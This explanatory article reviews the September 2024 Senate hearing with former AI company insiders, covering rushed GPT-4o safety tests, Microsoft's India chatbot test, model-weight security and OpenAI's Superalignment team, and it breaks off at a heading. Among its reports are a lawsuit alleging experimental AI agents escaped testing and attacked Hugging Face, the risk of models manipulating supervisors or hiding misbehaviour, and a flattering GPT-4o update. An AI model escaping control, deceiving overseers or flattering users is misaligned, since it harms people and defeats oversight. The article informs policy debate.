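# Senate testimony by former AI company insiders on safety practices

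## What was the September 2024 hearing, and what had AI companies promised before it?

On 17 September 2024, four people formerly at OpenAI, Google and Meta testified to a US Senate subcommittee about how those companies handle AI safety. They were William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. The hearing was titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". An insider here is someone who has worked at an AI company or sat on its board and speaks from that experience, usually after leaving.

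No federal statute at the time required a developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The public relied largely on promises developers had made to Congress, to the White House and in their own published policies. The senators wanted to know whether and how the companies had acted on those promises internally.

### How a Senate hearing works

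The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law deals with online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies, according to the hearing notice from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In 2024, Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

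The chair chooses the topic and invites the witnesses, usually in consultation with the ranking member, and the minority can ask for its own witnesses. A panel therefore reflects what its conveners want to hear about. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, none of whom spoke for OpenAI, Google or Meta, so the companies' accounts have to come from other sources.

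Each witness files written testimony, which is often fuller and more exact than the short version they then read aloud. Blumenthal had the four stand and swear to tell the truth. Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, which gives sworn testimony some weight that a podcast interview lacks, but witnesses can still make honest mistakes or bad forecasts. Senators then question the panel in rounds of five minutes each. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that seven senators did so that afternoon. The format favours brevity over depth. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) shows Senator John Kennedy cutting into one of Harris's answers with "Yes or no, please, sir", and senators coming and going because of a floor vote and other hearings. Blumenthal asked most of the later questions.

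After a hearing, senators can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, and the answers become part of the official record. *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of an earlier hearing in the same series, includes such answers from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

A hearing can put evidence on the public record, embarrass people and help prepare a bill, but it cannot fine a company or change a rule. Both houses of Congress would still have to pass the bill. Blumenthal and Hawley had already outlined one in their 2023 framework, and they asked the witnesses how to improve it.

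Quotations from the September 2024 hearing may contain errors, because most people take them from Hendrix's transcript, which the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press put online the next day. Official transcripts come late. For example, the government printed the record of the subcommittee's April 2024 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), more than a year after the event. Tech Policy Press describes Hendrix's version as "lightly edited", and its errors look like those of speech-recognition software. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 appear as the "4.0 model" and "GPT-01", and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, appears at one point as "San Altman". In its *Transcript* of another Senate hearing, on privacy, Tech Policy Press tells readers to check the official video before quoting anyone.

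The written testimony is the safer source wherever a witness made the same point on paper, though it has slips of its own. For example, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony*, calls the new system "GPT-o1". The written and spoken wording also differ in places. Saunders wrote that a security weakness had been open to "hundreds of other engineers", but the transcript has "employees". Witnesses' answers to senators' questions are recorded only in the transcript and the video.

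### Why the senators wanted insiders

The September 2024 hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in the two-year Congress. Leach (2026) studied all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and lists their 21 witnesses. Serving technology executives were the largest group at the first five hearings, filling eight of the seventeen witness places. The count is ten if it includes two professors whom Leach classes as part academic, part industry.

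Leach argues that senators repeated the industry's claims but left out the caveats. For example, Altman told them in 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal named curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses". Leach, a critic of the industry, chose the quotations to illustrate a thesis, so they show that this happened but not how often it did.

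Hawley said he wanted to hear from insiders because executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". People who had left the companies had less of one, and with them, he said, "we start to test those promises". Blumenthal said the witnesses had seen firsthand where the companies did well on safety and where they fell short, and could speak to the need for enforceable rules. Pointing to social media, he said Congress had trusted those companies for years and had acted too little and too late. Both senators already wanted a law and had drafted the outline of one.

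### What Altman told the subcommittee in 2023

Altman had testified before the same subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that before releasing each new version of a model, OpenAI tests it extensively, asks outside experts for feedback, adjusts its behaviour (partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers) and sets up safety and monitoring systems. He wrote that this work took more than six months for GPT-4. Outside experts tested the model for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary check of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own.

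He also said that OpenAI kept "strict internal security controls", paid outsiders to try to break in, and had built defences against employees copying its models. A nonprofit board governed the company, he said. Most of its directors were independent and held no shares, and their duty was to the mission of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks), not to investors. Saunders later testified about those security controls as a former employee, and Toner had been one of those directors.

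In September 2024, Hawley read out a version of Altman's promise in which outside experts supply "detailed reviews and independent audits". In his written testimony, Altman mentioned only "feedback". An auditor normally checks a product against a standard and reports whether it passes, while an expert who gives feedback may do neither. Altman did write that independent experts ought to validate OpenAI's safety approach, but he said the company was still exploring further outside validation.

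Hawley asked Toner whether the version he had read out was accurate. She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the question was how much is enough and who decides. Her reading of the text seems right, because Altman named kinds of work but did not say how much of it OpenAI would do or what result would stop a release.

Altman's testimony also proposed rules for the whole industry. He wrote that government should consider licensing or registering models above a certain level of capability, and that developers should meet safety requirements that include testing models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. By the summer of 2024, two Democratic legislators, Warren and Trahan, were holding him to this standard and quoted the passage in *Letter to Sam Altman*. However, he had endorsed the standard for a future law and was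 not describing what OpenAI already did.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Blumenthal praised the administration for acting when his subcommittee met four days later, according to a law firm's note to clients, Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023). The companies promised to do eight things:

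- test models before release, with their own staff and with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with one another, with governments and with researchers;
- guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and that a thief would need to copy it) against both intruders and their own staff;
- give outsiders a way to find and report weaknesses;
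- develop watermarks or similar means of showing that AI made a picture or recording;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
- give priority to research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. The tests had no pass mark, companies faced no penalty for skipping them, and no agency was responsible for checking. A year later, five senators, including Schatz and Luján, were still asking OpenAI, in *Letter to OpenAI*, for documents showing how it planned to meet its commitments. Harris told the September 2024 hearing that he had seen "very little clear progress" in the industry as a whole, though his opening statement did not go through the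 commitments one by one.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made the most specific of these promises in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards a release needs. The first version, published in December 2023, committed OpenAI to grading its most advanced models in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, once without safeguards and once with them.

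OpenAI could release a model only if its second grade was medium or below in every area, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or below. Staff were to repeat the tests during training each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled. An internal advisory group would review the results, OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the leadership.

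A model is graded medium for biological risk if it gives meaningful help to people who are already experts. Saunders described high-risk models to Blumenthal as ones that could carry out unprecedented cyberattacks or start to help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI has since revised the policy, but the 2025 wording that Sanders quotes in *AI Pause Letter* still committed the company to "halt further development" at the most dangerous level until strong safeguards were in place.

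*Written testimony* (Toner, 2024) classes the framework, along with similar policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as a voluntary "if-then commitment", under which a company takes a given precaution if a test shows that a model has a given ability. The framework went well beyond what Altman had told the Senate, because it specified a test result that would block a release. However, OpenAI still designed the tests, graded its own models and could rewrite the policy whenever it chose.

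### Who the witnesses were, and how they left

Midway through the hearing, Blumenthal said that "all of the witnesses that we have before us today" had left AI companies over concerns about commitment to safety. Later he said, more loosely but accurately, that they had left companies or "disassociated" themselves from them in one way or another.

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on the team that became the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and he resigned in February 2024. He told the subcommittee that he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He had already said much the same in public. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports a podcast interview in which Saunders said he had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". He attached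 to his testimony the Right to Warn letter, a public appeal by current and former AI company employees for the freedom to raise concerns.

Toner, a policy researcher who helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, was never an OpenAI employee. She sat on its nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Toner lost her seat in the deal that brought him back. At the hearing, Hawley quoted her as saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI had announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive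 because of what he tells them about safety.

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 after working at Microsoft and founded the company's Ethical AI team with the "kindness and support" of Google executives (Mitchell, 2024, *Written Testimony*). She hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. In late 2020, Gebru left during a dispute over the company's treatment of Black employees and a research paper Mitchell had co-written on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

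Google and Mitchell explain that dismissal differently. Google's statement, printed in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021), cites multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's account, reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021), is that Google had locked her out of its systems five weeks earlier, after she used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Her union said it was concerned that Google was retaliating against her for her activism and her support of Gebru. Both sides agree that she was collecting material from Google's systems but disagree about whether that was the real reason for firing her. Research on the risks of AI was part of the background, but neither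 side says she left over safety. Mitchell's written testimony does not mention the dismissal. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and she testified in a personal capacity.

Harris worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams. He then taught at the University of California, Berkeley, advised a California group that campaigns for technology laws, and helped draft two state bills on election deepfakes. He harshly criticized the industry at the hearing but gave no reason for leaving Meta.

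## Did OpenAI rush its safety testing?

Saunders and Toner both told the subcommittee that commercial release dates determine how much safety work gets done. In his written testimony, Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous abilities, but wrote that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss such an ability in a future model. According to Hendrix's transcript, he told Blumenthal that OpenAI would start telling customers it was going to ship by a certain date, and the amount of safety work then depended on that date and on "office politics". He blamed the enormous incentive for companies to be seen as leading in AI.

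Saunders did not name a model whose tests OpenAI had cut short. The only dangerous ability he described was in OpenAI's new model, o1, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had found this in its own tests and published the result a few days before the hearing. His testimony describes a habit of hurried testing and a risk, but no case in which OpenAI released a dangerous model because it had rushed the tests.

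Toner wrote that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do, when the launch should wait until the model meets a clear safety standard. "Imagine if rocket launches were planned the same way," she added. In her view, this happens even at companies that are trying hard to do the right thing, because competitors and investors push them to move fast and nobody has established how much testing is enough.

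She also wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples from public reporting, since she owed OpenAI confidentiality about much of what she knew. They were the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to users in India without the approval of a joint safety board.

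### The week of tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Toner said OpenAI knew the Google event might upstage the launch, and that people inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI could not fully carry out its safety commitments beforehand. Toner had left the board six months before the launch and Saunders had resigned in February, so the best evidence comes from a July 2024 Washington Post account, reprinted in the Sun Journal. It was based on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who spoke anonymously to discuss sensitive company information.

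OpenAI had promised these tests in its Preparedness Framework. They were meant to find out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm or death for many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the policy. If the risks looked high enough, the policy called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with postdoctoral experience.

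The representative said it was clear by April that time would be tight. He and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start testing as soon as it had the final model. It booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, that the panel would have little time for its review.

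Before safety tests of GPT-4o began, OpenAI invited employees to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the model. One of the three people complained to the Post that OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The team then ran the tests in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Many of them had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI was treating its new policy as an afterthought.

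OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, to comply with its White House commitments, and had held back some audio and visual features while it continued its safety work. The representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", that this was "just not the best way to do it", and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

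The two sides therefore agree about the week, the pressure and the short time for review, but disagree about whether the week was enough. The party was embarrassing but proves little by itself, because companies plan events around launches that they may still cancel. The fallback plan is stronger evidence, and it supports both sides. It shows that OpenAI had thought about what to do if the model failed, which is the strongest point in the company's favour. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) left out this point when it retold the story. However, under the plan a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched but apparently not the date, which is very close to what Saunders and Toner described. The plan could also work only if a week was long enough for an alarming result to appear.

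That week can't fairly be compared with the more than six months that Altman told the Senate OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, because the six months covered all the safety work on GPT-4 and the week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, more than 100 outside testers examined versions of the model from early March to late June. Part of that work came after the launch, when OpenAI had released the text and image features but not yet the new voice.

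The same report graded GPT-4o low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI's policy allowed the release of models graded medium or lower, so GPT-4o passed, as the company's staff had expected. Ten days after the hearing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the safety staff had nine days, worked very long hours and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI stood by the medium grade and the decision to release.

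OpenAI rushed these tests, judging by the facts its own representative accepted. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o would have failed a longer round of the same tests, although the Journal's report suggests that the first results were less certain than they looked. The employees' complaint matters even if the model was safe, because OpenAI had written the policy for much more dangerous models, and its first serious use tested whether the company would allow enough time to follow it.

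### Microsoft's test in India

Toner's other example concerned the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to approve releases of OpenAI's models in the two companies' products. Microsoft told the British government, in a statement of its safety policies, that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them. They had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Microsoft said they had put several models, including GPT-4, through this process.

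The first public trace of Microsoft's chatbot test in India is a complaint posted on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A user wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post three months later, when journalists were getting similar replies from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Fortune could not confirm that the replies in the post were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Semafor noted that Microsoft had not at first revealed the Indian test or what it had learned from it.

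The public did not know which model Microsoft had used or whether the safety board had approved it. In a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald carried, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that April, said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. In his experience, safety procedures like this one rarely seemed to slow anything down.

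Microsoft at first denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft changed its account after the article appeared. The Times reported that Shaw, after further investigation, said Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

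That admission, made three months before Toner testified, settles the main point in her favour. It does not fully support her statement that Microsoft "launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users", because Microsoft admitted to a small test of an early version. Kokotajlo's claim that the board then failed to act is partly second-hand, but it fits Microsoft's statement that approval came afterwards. Seeking approval after a test has started can still prevent a wider release, but it cannot protect people who have already used the product.

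The case is also weaker evidence about OpenAI than the GPT-4o launch, because Microsoft ran the test. Toner called it a "breach by Microsoft". There are signs that OpenAI was the more cautious partner at the time. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's false and strange answers, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The example shows that one company could bypass the two companies' procedure for approving releases without the other finding out in time, but it doesn't show that OpenAI hurried its own tests.

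In May 2026, Murati testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), drawing on courtroom reporting, describes her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

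The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing it without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one. The lawyer put this claim to an expert on nonprofit boards, who had to assume it was true. Murati's evidence is better because she was the executive Altman spoke to and she was under oath. But she now runs a rival AI company, and the model may have gone through other tests even if it skipped one board's review. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with that of Toner and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had an interest in making the incident look as bad as possible.

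### How a company can keep its word and still test too little

Hawley wanted to know how these incidents fitted with the assurances Altman gave the subcommittee in 2023. He read out his version of those assurances and asked Toner whether it was accurate in her experience.

"I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," Toner replied. "The question is how much is enough." She also asked who makes those decisions and what incentives drive them. She said the wording of any commitment leaves many detailed decisions to whoever carries it out, such as what information to share, with whom and when. A safety team, she said, might help design a product from the start, or it might receive a nearly finished product a couple of weeks before the deadline, with instructions to do what it can. Toner said she was describing what she had heard from across the industry,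 not a particular incident at OpenAI.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it, used outside experts, adjusted the model's behaviour and monitored it after release, so the company could truthfully say it had done everything on Altman's list. Held could also truthfully say it had met the White House commitments, which called for internal and external tests but set no minimum time for them. The Preparedness Framework specified a result that would block a release, but not how many days the testers or the Safety Advisory Group should have. Employees could therefore honestly believe that the company had "failed at the process" while its spokesperson honestly said that it had complied.

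A company in this position can weaken a promise without breaking it. Suppose a test is meant to find out whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. The testers need time to learn how the model responds, try different instructions and give it suitable tools. If they stop after a few days, a low score will not show whether the model lacks the ability or they have not yet found how to bring it out. The company can then accurately report that the model passed, even though a longer test might have produced another result. An outside auditor could ask how hard the testers had tried. In her written testimony, Toner recommends that Congress build up such auditors, so that legislators need not rely on companies' descriptions of their own work.

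Toner's answer also counts in OpenAI's favour. She was a hostile witness, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, but she declined when Hawley gave her the chance to say that Altman had misled the Senate. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She said that it depended on how fast the research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong. She was judging OpenAI's readiness for future models, not saying that its 2024 products were unsafe.

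She added that people at several companies had told her they wanted rules from outside. They said "please help us slow down", because a rule that binds every company gives staff something to point to when a deadline approaches. OpenAI's preparedness team had a rule in the company's own policy, but in May 2024 it was not enough to postpone the deadline.

### The preparedness team and the board's safety committee

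In July 2024, two months after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI moved the head of its preparedness team, Aleksander Madry, to a research job on AI reasoning. Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led the team since OpenAI announced it. Toner told Hawley she worried about what the change meant for the team's influence on the rest of the company. OpenAI said Madry would keep working on safety in his new role, and Altman wrote that two other senior employees were taking over the team as part of an effort to unify the company's safety work.

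Toner was concerned about what happens to a team like preparedness when the leaders above it also have to ship products and attract investors. She did not say that OpenAI had punished Madry, and there is no public evidence that it had. The preparedness representative who spoke to the Post had said that the team had the full support of top executives. The change of head soon after the team's first big test is a reason to ask whether commercial pressure affected the team, but it is not enough to show that it did.

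OpenAI had meanwhile made its board partly responsible for supervising releases. In May 2024, shortly after it began training a new flagship model, it had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. On 16 September 2024, the day before the hearing, OpenAI announced the results of the committee's first review and changed its membership. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all directors of OpenAI.

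The company said it would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. The committee had already reviewed the tests of o1, the model that Saunders discussed the next day. OpenAI had no witness at the hearing, so this announcement was its most substantial public answer that week to the charge that commercial leaders decide when a model is safe enough.

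When OpenAI shortened the GPT-4o tests, executives responsible for the launch agreed on the fallback plan. The new arrangement was a real change on paper, because it gave directors who did not run the company explicit authority to hold a model back. But the committee was still part of OpenAI's board, and the announcement set no minimum length for tests. The members also depend on employees to tell them what has happened. If an executive says that a model does not need a review, as Murati testified that Altman had, a supervisory body can intervene only if somebody checks that claim.

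It is hard to tell from outside how the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. By then the committee had become part of OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed the company to reorganise as a for-profit under the control of its nonprofit foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of that deal in October 2026, says that the foundation and the business have almost the same directors, with only two of the foundation's eleven not also on the business's board. Kolter, the committee's chair, is one of those two, which makes him more independent than most of his colleagues.

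### How long testing takes now

OpenAI's promise to allow more time for testing after GPT-4o does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers just days to examine its newest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a more capable successor to o1. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing, which is the best available argument that the length of testing matters.

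OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible for existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of questions through a model overnight, and a test that took weeks in 2022 need not take weeks in 2025. Automation helps less with problems nobody has thought of yet, because somebody has to notice a problem before they can write a test for it.

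METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had access to o3 for three weeks before the release, longer than the shortest testing period the Financial Times reported. METR also said it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time and warned that the results were preliminary. The Financial Times also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions than the one released to the public. OpenAI said that these were basically identical to the final model.

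A failure later that month shows why the length of safety testing is not enough to judge its quality. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, but none of the standard tests measured flattery. More time might have helped, but OpenAI already had a warning from its testers and gave it less weight than the test and trial results. The company said afterwards that it would treat such concerns as a reason to block a launch.

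By 2026 the argument had moved from how long OpenAI tests its models to whether it can test them safely. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. In November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident that the company had disclosed in July. AI agents running on its experimental models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer when she testified.

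According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has yet to rule on these claims. The state blames a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety, as former insiders did in their 2024 testimony, but its claims do not show that OpenAI tested any model for too few days.

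Saunders and Toner worried about companies releasing models before finishing their tests, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions. A later release date would therefore not have prevented the harm, and longer testing in the same insecure environment could have given the agents more time to do damage.

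## Did OpenAI neglect security and the control of future AI?

Saunders's main security concern in 2024 was the theft of OpenAI's models. He told the subcommittee that the company had left its best systems open to theft by its own staff, and that the team studying how to control far more capable AI had struggled to get the resources it needed. He also described what OpenAI's newest model could do and estimated how soon AI might become dangerous. These claims are easier to check than the general charge of haste, because most of them involve a number, a date or a published result.

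### Who could have taken GPT-4

In his written testimony, Saunders described "long periods of time where there were vulnerabilities" that would have let him or hundreds of colleagues bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

Saunders did not say that anyone had done this, and he gave no dates. But GPT-4 existed in an early form by late 2022 and he resigned in February 2024, so at least one of the periods probably fell between those dates. His account does not contradict Altman's 2023 assurance about strict internal controls, since a company can have controls that hundreds of its engineers can get around. The weakness also would not have broken the White House commitment on model weights, which did not cover models already on the market,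 such as GPT-4.

Saunders told Blumenthal that the cause was a company goal called "maintaining research velocity". According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

The best-documented security failure at OpenAI in those years was a hack of its internal messaging systems in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed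 the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Altman described OpenAI's security to the Senate in May 2023, but the public did not learn of the breach until July 2024.

That breach involved an outsider and messages, while Saunders spoke of insiders and models, so it doesn't confirm what he said. But it led another employee, technical program manager Leopold Aschenbrenner, to send the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said that the company accused him of leaking information and that its real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Fortune (2024) covered the breach together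 with a separate flaw in an OpenAI app, which the company had fixed by encrypting users' conversations.

Aschenbrenner's memo is useful evidence because he wrote it while working at OpenAI and sent it to people who could have checked its claims. But he and Saunders both worked on the Superalignment team, so the two complaints come from the same small group of colleagues.

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". In June 2024, three months before the hearing, OpenAI published an outline of how it protects the supercomputers that train its models. McKay called the outline a rare glimpse in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Neither statement rebuts Saunders's testimony, because a well-designed system can still have a serious flaw for months. Other AI companies probably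 had the same problem. In early 2024, the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

OpenAI later tightened its rules on access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, drawing on a 2025 Financial Times report, describes fingerprint-style biometric controls, internal systems that stay offline unless someone approves a connection, and a rule that employees may open only projects they are cleared for. OpenAI had already restricted discussion of o1 in this way while developing it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the effort began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that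 it was investing heavily in security and insisted that it was not reacting to a particular breach. In a description of its security for partner countries, OpenAI lists insider threats among the dangers it spends money to counter.

These measures make Saunders's account more believable, since a new rule limiting what employees can open suggests that they could previously open more. They also support OpenAI's claim that it was improving, a claim Saunders had predicted. The public still does not know what the weakness was, how long it lasted, whether managers knew about it or whether anyone exploited it, and no senator asked Saunders these questions.

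A theft of GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI's business but might not have hurt many people outside the company. Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival developer Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that a thief who took her company's latest model could probably not do great harm to society. Saunders was thinking about later models. He told Blumenthal that a developer would have to "nail security" first, so that nobody could steal a dangerous system before the developer had worked out what it could do. If a foreign government stole one, he said, its country and the developer's could end up in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use the system.

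### What the Superalignment team was for

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that OpenAI's existing methods relied on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The company admitted that it had no solution.

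Saunders described the same difficulty to the senators. Supervisors reward a model when it *appears* to be doing the right thing. That works while they can tell whether it really is, but a sufficiently capable system might learn to manipulate them or hide its misbehaviour until after its release.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To get there, it would use AI to help people judge the output of other AI, and study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks people can't. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also train some models to misbehave and test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years, though it said success was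 not guaranteed.

All of this requires training and running large models, so the team could not do much without computing power, or "compute".

### What OpenAI promised when it promised 20%

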